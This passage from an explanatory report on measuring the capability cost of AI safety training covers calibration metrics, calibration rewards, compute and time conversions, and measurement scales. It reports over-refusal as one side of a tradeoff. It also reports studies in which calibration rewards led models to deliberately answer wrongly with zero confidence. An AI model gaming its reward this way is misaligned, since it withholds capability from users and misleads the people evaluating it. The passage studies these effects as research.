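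Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. A harmful request has only a lower limit on caution, and a harmless one has only an upper limit, which is why more caution improves harm refusal but worsens over-refusal.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each propensity, and GPT-4.1 assigned the limits from a written rubric. They then used system prompts to push 12 language models towards each of seven levels, from −3 to +3. In most cases, the estimated propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted level, but there were exceptions, such as 0.12 for one model's introversion.

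Knowing the propensities also helped slightly in predicting which answers would be right. The improvement was clear on benchmarks the predictor had not been trained on and negligible on the others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a common set of propensities and rubrics so that different studies can produce comparable profiles.

Levels from a shared rubric still form only an ordinal scale. The useful results for estimating a tradeoff are the failures from too little caution and those from too much, each measured before and after training.

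### Three measures of calibration

In the invented calibration case, training lowers a knowledge score from 71% to 69%. In return, the model's confidence should become more informative, which researchers commonly measure in three ways.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculates:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

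The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

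Five invented models show how the measures relate to accuracy:

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 95% on half, 45% on half, both accurate | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 30% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
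| 0% | 0% on every answer | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The second and fourth models get identical results on all three calibration measures, although one is right more than twice as often. ECE and AUROC don't reward accuracy, and the Brier score rewards it only in part. For a model that always states its true accuracy p, the Brier score is p × (1 − p), which improves as accuracy rises above 50% but also as it falls below 50%. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy fixes this, because the result for the same model is p², which always rises with accuracy.

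### Calibration training that keeps accuracy

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the quantity in the last column as a training reward. A model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence. The paper proves that the model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that the answer is right.

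They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table compares the result with training for correctness alone, on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
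| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved greatly, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points on HotpotQA but rose by 2.3 points elsewhere. Damani and colleagues reasonably call the HotpotQA accuracies comparable, since a 0.9-point difference on 1,000 questions would usually be within the noise. In a second experiment on maths, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7% while ECE improved from 0.26 to 0.10.

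Two results complicate the conclusion that calibration can improve without any loss elsewhere. A maths model that first learned from examples of uncertainty analysis had an even lower ECE, 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after correctness-only training. The new reward also produced longer answers on HotpotQA, 249 tokens instead of 92. When the researchers told the model to skip its uncertainty analysis, it used 113 tokens, but ECE rose to 0.09.

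### Calibration training that destroys accuracy

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how much depends on the reward. These are their results for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on a similar version of HotpotQA:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
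| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| Correctness and log loss | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Correctness and double-weight Brier score | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 41.7% | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Log loss and the Brier score both penalise inaccurate confidence. When trained on either one alone, the model learned to answer wrongly every time and state zero confidence, on all four datasets. The ECE is 0.005 rather than 0 only because Tan and colleagues convert a stated confidence of 0 into 0.5/101, or about 0.005, and a model that is always wrong is off by exactly that amount.

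The third row is more troubling because its reward does include correctness. The model has excellent ECE, Brier and AUROC scores, yet it lost more than three-quarters of its correct answers.

The double-weight Brier reward shows why this happens. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong on all such questions. In the experiment, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions, from 21.0% to 9.6%, and by less than a sixth on the easy ones.

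The reward in the fifth row, which Damani and colleagues used, removes this incentive. So does Overconfidence-4, which penalises overconfidence slightly less than underconfidence. However, removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a good result. On the maths dataset DeepMath-103K, a model trained with another reward that has the same theoretical protection reached only 26.4% accuracy, compared with 42.4% with a reward for correctness alone.

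### What a two-point cost of calibration must specify

A third study, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), shows a capability loss of almost exactly two points. Yu, Niu and colleagues sample several answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and take agreement as a sign of confidence, rather than asking the model for its confidence. Their training rewards right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them.

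Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.9% accuracy over four question-answering datasets after correctness-only training and 43.0% with the semantic reward, a drop of 1.8 points before rounding. Average ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.108, and AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.834. Training with the semantic reward raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the untrained model's 41.6%. On HotpotQA alone, accuracy was 3.8 points lower with the semantic reward than after correctness-only training.

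How much the lower accuracy matters also depends on how people use the model's confidence. The model trained with the semantic reward had lower overall accuracy, but it was better for users who accept only the answers with the highest confidence. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the share of accepted answers that were right was 63.6% with the semantic reward and 62.2% with correctness-only training.

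Yu and colleagues also tested the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. In all three model families, it lowered average ECE but also lowered AUROC compared with the untrained model. They point out that a nearly constant confidence equal to the average accuracy gives a low ECE but can't separate right answers from wrong ones, as in the second invented model above. The comparison isn't exact, because they took confidence from stated numbers in one case and from agreement between samples in the other.

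Anyone who claims that calibration lowers accuracy by two points should therefore name the baseline, which should be a model trained for correctness on the same data with the same budget. They should also state whether the test resembles the training data and how they score "I don't know". For the gain in calibration, they should explain how they obtained the confidence scores and report ECE with its number of bins, AUROC and the Brier score, all computed from the same answers as the accuracy. ECE isn't enough by itself because it can be low even when the model's confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

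### Why there is no exchange rate

The safety and capability scales have separate units, so the ratio of safety gain to capability loss depends on the units chosen. In the refusal example, the better method gains 0.61 logits on the combined safety measure. If it also loses 0.13 logits of ability, the ratio is 4.7. But if an analyst restates the safety gain in standard deviations across models, and one standard deviation is two logits, the ratio becomes 2.3 for the same models.

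Even with units fixed by convention, a measurement model only describes how much each quantity changed, not how much people should care about the change. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million maths questions a day. A safety method reduces harmful compliance from 5% to 2% and maths accuracy by two percentage points. The service then gives 30 fewer harmful answers and 20,000 more wrong maths answers each day. Few people would accept that trade if the harmful answers were crude jokes, but most would if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

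Correlations across existing models don't supply the missing rate either. The correlation of about −0.7 between harm refusal and over-refusal describes the models developers have built so far. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* argues that even within safety, any combined score contains a choice about how to value different outcomes. A developer can make that choice openly by publishing the weights it used and the weight at which two methods would tie.

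### Comparisons that need no exchange rate

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Anyone who values both safety and capability should prefer the dominant method, however they weight the two. Dominance depends only on the order of the results, so rescaling a measure does not change it as long as the order stays the same.

Damani and colleagues found that the Brier reward dominates the separate classifier on the six datasets other than HotpotQA, with better accuracy, ECE and AUROC. Neither dominates on HotpotQA, because accuracy is 0.9 points higher with the classifier. On DeepMath-103K, Tan and colleagues found that Overconfidence-4 beat correctness-only training on both accuracy (42.9% against 42.4%) and ECE (0.016 against 0.569). The accuracy lead is small enough to be noise, so a careful claim would combine a significant safety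 gain with a non-inferiority test on capability. Dominance also becomes rarer as more measures are added. The Brier reward, for example, no longer dominates if its extra tokens count against it.

When no method dominates all the others, the evaluator can plot each method's safety against its capability and draw the Pareto frontier, the curve through every method that no other method dominates. A new method is progress if it lies beyond this curve, and developers with different values can pick different points on it.

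The curve is only as reliable as its safety measure. Plotting the six HotpotQA rewards by accuracy and ECE puts the model that is always wrong on the curve, because it has the lowest ECE. Overconfidence-4 dominates the two mixed rewards that encouraged deliberate failure, but both mixed rewards would be on the curve if AUROC replaced ECE.

Measuring capability loss at a fixed safety target avoids this if the target covers everything that matters, as Canale's limit on harmless refusals helps to ensure for refusal training. For calibration, the target might be an ECE of at most 0.05 and an AUROC of at least 0.70. Three rewards meet that target on HotpotQA. Compared with correctness-only training, capability falls by 0.4 points under Overconfidence-4, 13.4 under the double-weight Brier reward and 32.5 under correctness with log loss. The ordinary Brier reward narrowly misses the target, with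 an ECE of 0.064.

On BigMath, a set of maths problems, the two best rewards switch places. The ordinary Brier reward meets the same target while losing 0.6 points, and Overconfidence-4 misses it with an ECE of 0.056. A developer who wants to claim that one method loses fewer points than another should therefore choose both the benchmarks and the target before training.

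## Express the cost as compute, time or task length

Stating a capability loss in points or logits gives little idea of how hard it would be to make up. Developers can often recover the capability by using more computing power, either in training or to let the model make more attempts at each task. A compute-equivalent cost expresses the loss as the amount of computing power that would restore it, or that the loss is equivalent to.

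### Extra computing power for each answer

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike proposes measuring the tax in inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer requests. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the baseline's performance, the tax is T%.

Leike gives two examples. A model that always has to run best-of-2, which means generating two answers and keeping the better one, does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike calculates 4 × 10% = 40%. But the baseline would also have generated one of those four answers, so only three are extra. The total work is:

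0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.30

The tax is therefore 30%. Leike's second calculation, applied to the first example, would give 200% instead of 100%.

Best-of-n also needs some way to pick the best answer. Programmers can run tests on code, but for many other tasks the selector is another model, which makes mistakes and uses computing power of its own. With a perfect selector, the chance of success from k independent answers is:

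P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes p from an item response model and averages the result over all the items. An analyst can use the same formula to convert an ability loss into an inference tax. On the three-block benchmark, the safety-trained model (ability −0.13) scores 48.0% with one answer per item and 63.3% with two. Letting it answer a random 13% of the items twice would bring it back to the baseline's 50%, so the tax is 13%.

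Truong and colleagues tested the formula on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 answers per question. Given 50 answers per question, it predicted the effect of further sampling better than the raw success rates did for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. They call this evidence preliminary, and left out questions that the models almost never answered correctly, which are the ones where extra sampling helps least. If safety training makes a model refuse a question every time, p is zero and more attempts won't produce a correct answer.

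### The tax depends on the budget

For models that reason at length, a developer can raise the token budget instead of sampling more answers. These invented scores show how the cost of one safety method might change with the budget:

| Tokens per task | Baseline | Safety-trained model | Loss in points | Tokens needed to match the baseline | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 60% | 56% | 4 | 5,900 | 49% |
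| 8,000 | 66% | 63% | 3 | 12,100 | 52% |
| 16,000 | 70% | 68% | 2 | 25,400 | 59% |
| 32,000 | 72% | 71% | 1 | More than 32,000 | Unknown |

The fifth column interpolates between the measured scores, treating each doubling of the budget as an equal step. As the budget grows, the loss shrinks from four points to one, but the tax rises because both models gain less from each further doubling. A developer who reports only the last row could claim a loss of one point without knowing whether any budget would recover it.

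A safety method can also increase token use as a side effect. Calibration training by Damani and colleagues made the average answer on HotpotQA 2.7 times as long. Total compute rose by a smaller factor because it also includes reading the supplied paragraphs. An evaluator should report tokens used alongside the score, or compare the models with and without the method at an equal budget.

How much a tax matters depends on how the AI system is used. Leike suggests that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. For AI systems that do alignment research, far larger taxes could be acceptable. If the research would cost 1% of the budget for developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget.

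### What GPT-4 loses to a sparse autoencoder

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which Leike also co-authored, expresses a loss as training compute instead. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity at one layer of a model with a few active features from a very large set, then reconstructs the original activity from those features. Researchers hope that the features are easier to understand than the raw activity.

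The OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. To find out how much it missed, they ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the original activity and measured its prediction loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. Earlier researchers had compared this result with the damage from setting the activity to zero:

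fidelity = (loss when zeroed − loss with autoencoder) / (loss when zeroed − original loss)

The autoencoder scored 98.2% on fidelity, but zeroing the activity does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the original loss is 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 12.0, a fidelity of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. The percentage doesn't show whether that increase of 0.18 is large.

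Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore estimated how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss, that is, to predict text about as well as GPT-4 did with the autoencoder in place. They found that it would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The substitution is equivalent to a tenfold reduction in training compute. This ratio is clearer than "10% of the compute", which a reader could easily mistake for a 10% reduction. The substitution reduces capability only if people use the altered model. A developer who studies GPT-4 through the autoencoder but gives users the ordinary version loses no capability, and the tenfold figure then measures how much of GPT-4's behaviour the autoencoder fails to capture.

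### An interpretable design at 100 to 1,000 times the compute

In the invented coding case, an interpretable design scored two points lower than a conventional one. Another OpenAI team, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), describes a real design of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights, the numbers a network learns, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers can more easily trace what it does.

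To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its prediction loss on the task at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense (ordinary) models with comparable pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections.

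The sparse and dense models were matched on pretraining loss, so by that measure the smaller circuits did not reduce capability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as dense models of comparable capability. With equal compute, the sparse model would have been much less capable. Researchers who make claims about an interpretable design should therefore specify whether they held capability or compute equal.

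Some of the inefficiency comes from today's chips. According to the paper's Appendix B, graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units and about 60 trillion outside them. The training method also calculates updates for weights that it then sets back to zero. Better software could reduce the inefficiency, but the team doesn't expect sparse networks to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. The overhead measured in arithmetic operations could therefore differ from the overhead measured in chip-hours.

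The team also plotted pretraining loss against circuit size for many models. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. Training on more text improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits, so a developer who recovers capability that way gives up some interpretability. A compute-equivalent cost is only meaningful if the safety gain stays fixed while the extra compute restores capability. The team had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

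A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switched off one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for the kind of text on which that weight mattered, and tested each rule on new text. In OpenAI's sparse code model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the strictest test, which required reliable scores across ten new samples of text. The rate was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. On the text used to write the rules, the rates had been 37.3% in the sparse code model and 12.0% in Pythia-70m. A single test on new text lowered them to 35.3% and 5.0%, so most of the fall in the sparse code model came from requiring reliable scores across all ten samples.

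Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also describe work by Drori (2026), who combined a sparse core with a dense output layer and got a better tradeoff than fully sparse training gives. Their own experiments support the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret, but they didn't measure compute, so their results give no reason to revise the factor of 100 to 1,000.

### Convert an ability loss into training compute

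When a safety method lowers a benchmark score, the analyst can convert the loss in four steps:

1. Test several models that share a training recipe but used different amounts of compute.
2. Fit a curve of ability against compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the safety-trained model's ability, and divide the baseline's compute by it.
4. Repeat the calculation with resampled items and models to get an interval.

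For the second step, Truong and colleagues found that a straight line works well:

ability ≈ a × log(compute) + b

If ability rises by one logit for every tenfold increase in compute, the 0.13-logit loss on the three-block benchmark corresponds to a factor of 10^0.13, or 1.35, in compute. The safety-trained model performs like a baseline trained with 26% less compute. Training with 35% more compute would make up the difference if the safety method still lowered ability by 0.13 logits in the larger model.

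The interval is wide. With 10% of the answers changed, it ran from a loss of 0.36 logits to a gain of 0.10, which converts to between 2.3 and 0.8 times the compute. Uncertainty in the slope hardly affects this result. If the slope has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of the converted loss, in powers of ten, rises only from 0.120 to 0.123. For large losses, however, most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. With the same standard errors, a two-logit loss converts to 100 times the compute, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 660 times.

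The straight line comes from 6,612 checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. Truong and colleagues tested whether results from the smaller models could predict which mixtures would be best at a billion parameters, using only 50 questions per benchmark. Their method did as well as the best conventional approach, which uses pretraining loss, on MMLU and the two ARC science benchmarks, and it was more reliable on four others. Ability estimated on ARC's easy questions also predicted how scores on its hard questions would rise with compute.

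Truong and colleagues found no useful trend with this method on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They attribute this to the questions having nearly uniform difficulty and discrimination, which means they give little information about ability. An analyst with such a benchmark therefore has no usable curve. Even a good curve may not suit the two models being compared, because Truong and colleagues fitted theirs to models straight from pretraining, and developers usually apply safety training later.

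### Convert the loss into months

A loss of ability can also be stated as time behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day:

months = 12 × ability lost / frontier's gain in ability per year

CAISI expressed a capability gap as time when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The forum user dprkay (2026) did the same in *dprkay's Shortform*, using a METR graph of Anthropic's models. The models in each of two pairs differed by 1.6 to 1.7 index points, which dprkay converted to three weeks using a trend of 29 points a year.

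In the earlier example, a two-point drop on each of ten benchmarks lowered the Epoch index by 0.8 points. At 29 points a year, that is ten days of progress. If the errors in the ten drops are independent, with a standard error of 1.4 points each, the 95% interval is 6 to 14 days. At half that rate of progress, the same loss would equal 20 days.

The rate of progress depends on the period and on whose models define the frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An analyst who used Anthropic's trend in early 2025 would therefore have reported a longer lag than one who used OpenAI's.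 Faster progress also shortens the measured lag for every safety method, even though the models lose as much ability as before.

Another way to get a figure in months is to estimate how long developers would need to find improvements that make up the loss without using more training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a 1.35-fold loss would take 2.9 months to make up.

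Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest a slower rate. They trained small models with combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that newer data made compute 12.0 times as effective, while newer models made it 3.7 times as effective. If the two gains multiply, compute became 44 times as effective over six years, or 1.9 times a year, and the same loss equals 5.7 months of progress. Their largest runs were tiny compared with those for commercial models, which may explain some of the difference.

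These figures exclude the time that safety work takes. Leike counts that delay as a separate tax, and recalls that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, compared with about three once OpenAI had the infrastructure. A method could set capability back by ten days and also delay release by three months.

### Convert the loss into task length

An analyst can also state the loss in human working time, as a shorter time horizon on METR's measure. If the log-odds of success fall steadily with each doubling of task length, an ability loss converts directly:

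doublings lost = ability lost / fall in log-odds per doubling

Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6 logits. A loss of 0.13 logits is then equivalent to 0.22 doublings, which shortens a 60-minute horizon to 52 minutes. The interval from a loss of 0.36 logits to a gain of 0.10 becomes 40 to 67 minutes.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) cite METR's finding that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, 0.22 doublings is about a month and a half. The horizon can also be converted into training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of compute and horizon within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about the same slope in both.

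Minutes of human work are easy to picture, but the measured horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. For example, a filter that blocks biology questions could leave a horizon based on software tasks unchanged. Both models also need to be run on the same version of METR's test.

Work that passes a test may still not be useful. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified fixes written by recent AI agents. A safety method could make more of those fixes unacceptable without shortening the measured horizon. The same page lists Alexander Barry's analysis of how modelling choices affect horizon estimates, so an analyst should use the same choices for both models.

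### Why the same loss can have several prices

Every conversion depends on the slope of a curve, and the slope varies with the task. If tenfold more compute adds one logit on maths but only 0.3 on commonsense questions, offsetting a 0.13-logit loss takes 1.35 times as much compute on maths and 2.7 times as much on commonsense questions.

Curves of pretraining loss also flatten towards a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Truong and colleagues give the usual form:

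loss = α × compute^(−β) + floor

If β = 0.15, a safety method that raises the prediction loss by 0.01 is equivalent to losing 12% of the baseline's training compute when the baseline loss is 0.5 above the floor, and 47% when it is 0.1 above. Near the floor, a small error in the measured loss or the estimated floor therefore changes the compute-equivalent cost substantially.

OpenAI's data show that the curve also moves over time. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published pretraining losses for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed the measure as a shared standard for developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' loss on held-out code from OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after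 February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

An increase of 0.01 in this loss equals five and a half months of progress at the old rate, but only a little over three weeks at the new rate. Converting a loss increase into months therefore requires stating the date and the trend used.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed research and a series of larger training runs may have coincided. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, but notes that the held-out dataset is small.

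Pretraining loss is also a flawed measure of safety costs because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

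In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress the measure misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this applies to closed models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss is therefore suitable for sparse networks and other designs that change pretraining. Refusal and calibration training come later, so the analyst needs a curve fitted to the benchmark scores of finished models to convert their costs.

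## Test whether the conclusion survives another choice of scale

Suppose safety training lowers a small model's benchmark score from 60% to 55% and a large model's score on the same benchmark from 95% to 93%. The capability loss is smaller for the large model when measured in percentage points (2 versus 5) but larger when measured in log-odds (0.36 versus 0.20).

Both sets of numbers describe the same answers correctly. Over a million questions, the small model gives 50,000 more wrong answers and the large one gives 20,000 more. But the large model's error rate rises by 40%, from 5% to 7%, while the small model's rises by 12.5%, from 40% to 45%. Someone who loses the same amount of money on each wrong answer should use percentage points. A claim that larger models lose less *capability* needs more support, because it assumes that capability is measured on an interval scale.

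### When every scale gives the same order

An increasing transformation replaces scores with other numbers but keeps them in the same order. Each drop covers the interval from the final score up to the baseline score. If one interval contains the other, the longer drop stays larger under every increasing transformation. If neither contains the other, some increasing transformation changes which drop is larger.

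To prove this, let model A fall from b to a and model B from d to c, and let g be the transformation. Then:

loss of A − loss of B = [g(b) − g(a)] − [g(d) − g(c)] = [g(b) − g(d)] + [g(c) − g(a)]

If A's interval contains B's, then b is at least d and c is at least a. Both brackets on the right are then zero or positive for any g, so A's loss is at least as large as B's. If neither interval contains the other, one model has both the higher baseline and the higher final score. Only that model's interval covers the highest scores, and only the other's covers the lowest. Either model's loss can therefore be made the larger one, the higher model's by stretching the top of the scale enough and the lower model's by stretching the bottom enough.

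A model that started higher than another and ended lower lost more on every scale. If it started higher and also ended higher, which model lost more depends on the scale.

The ranking of two safety methods applied to the same baseline always passes this test on a single benchmark, because both drops start from the same score. The ranking also stays the same when the drops are converted into compute or months, as long as both conversions use the same rising curve. The ratio between the drops can change, though. A drop from 90% to 80% is twice as large as a drop from 90% to 85% in percentage points, but 1.75 times as large in log-odds.

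The rule applies only when both drops are on the same scale, so it can't rank a loss on a maths test against a loss on a coding test. Linking the tests first only partly helps, because the losses Costa converted between MMLU and MMLU-Pro also varied with the transformation.

In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned that many interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, disappear when the scale changes. The ones that survive are those whose lines cross on a graph, as when the model that started higher ends lower. In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang rescaled American children's reading scores without changing their order. The gap between Black and white children had seemed to grow in the early school years, but plausible rescalings greatly reduced that growth in one dataset and reversed it in another.

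### Is ability an interval scale?

Researchers have disputed for half a century whether logits of ability form an interval scale. If they did, an analyst could settle the opening example by estimating both models' abilities and subtracting one from the other.

The best case for an interval scale rests on the Rasch model, or one-parameter item response model. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) presents it as a special case of additive conjoint measurement, a general theory of measurement for outcomes that depend on two factors, here an AI model's ability and an item's difficulty. If the order of the outcomes meets certain conditions, both factors have interval scales whose values can be added or subtracted to reproduce that order. One condition is that the items have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. Theorists had stated these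 conditions for outcomes without randomness, which made them hard to apply to real data. Perline and colleagues point out that the Rasch model avoids this difficulty because it predicts probabilities.

Under the Rasch model, equal losses in logits divide the odds of success by the same factor, regardless of the item's difficulty or the AI model's ability. For example, a loss of 0.5 logits divides the odds by 1.65. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* makes the stronger claim that the Rasch model is necessary and sufficient for turning ordinal counts into linear measures.

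The main objection is that other scales fit the same answers equally well. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, explains that any increasing transformation of ability leaves the predicted chances unchanged if the analyst re-expresses the items to match. For example, take the exponential of every ability and difficulty, and call the results strength and toughness. The Rasch formula becomes:

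odds of success = strength / toughness

Converting ability from logits to strength changes the sizes of the losses but none of the predictions. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 logits becomes a fall in strength from 7.39 to 4.48, a loss of 2.91. A fall from 0 to −0.5 logits becomes a fall from 1 to 0.61, a loss of 0.39. The two losses are equal in logits, but the first is about seven times the second in strength.

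Ability and difficulty combine by subtraction only on the logit scale or a linear rescaling of it, which a supporter of the Rasch model could cite as a reason to prefer logits. But exponentiating the logits gives a strength scale on which ability and difficulty combine by division, which also works. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats this strength scale as a true ratio scale of winning odds, because doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent.

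Supporters can also point out that the Rasch model is testable. An analyst can always choose a scale that makes one item's curve logistic, but whether hundreds of items have logistic curves on the same scale depends on the data. The model failed on the eight safety benchmarks where equal discrimination was rejected. But whenever the model fits, the strength version fits too, so a good fit doesn't show that equal differences in logits are equal amounts of ability.

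*The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (Lord, 1974) gives a practical reason to consider other scales. In six sets of test data, harder items tended to have higher discrimination, and transforming the ability scale could remove this correlation. The transformation has to stretch the upper part of the scale, where the items with higher discrimination are. A loss by a strong model would then count for more, relative to a loss by a weak one, than it does in logits.

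The psychologist Joel Michell objected that psychologists treat attributes such as ability as quantities without first testing whether they are. He also described a paradox in the Rasch model, which is that the distances on its scale depend on randomness in the answers. Without randomness, each test-taker would solve every item up to some difficulty and fail the rest, which would reveal the order of people and items but not the distances between them. Language models partly avoid this problem because an evaluator can measure the randomness directly by sampling many answers. But developers can also change the randomness by adjusting the sampling settings, and it would be odd if that changed the distance between two abilities.

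A natural alternative is to anchor the scale to the tasks. Choi studies a model in which 0 means a person can do none of the tasks in a defined domain and 1 means they can do all of them. In three simulations, the model was no more accurate than ordinary item response models. In a reanalysis of law school admission data, people with perfect scores were placed at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method, so defining the ends of a scale evidently doesn't fix the distances between them.

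*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends the doubt to AI. It separates two steps: from the score to whatever the test measures, and from that to what people care about. Both steps preserve rankings fairly well, but they preserve equal intervals only if each relationship is nearly exact. In the essay's example, if METR's time horizon rose in direct proportion to capability, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

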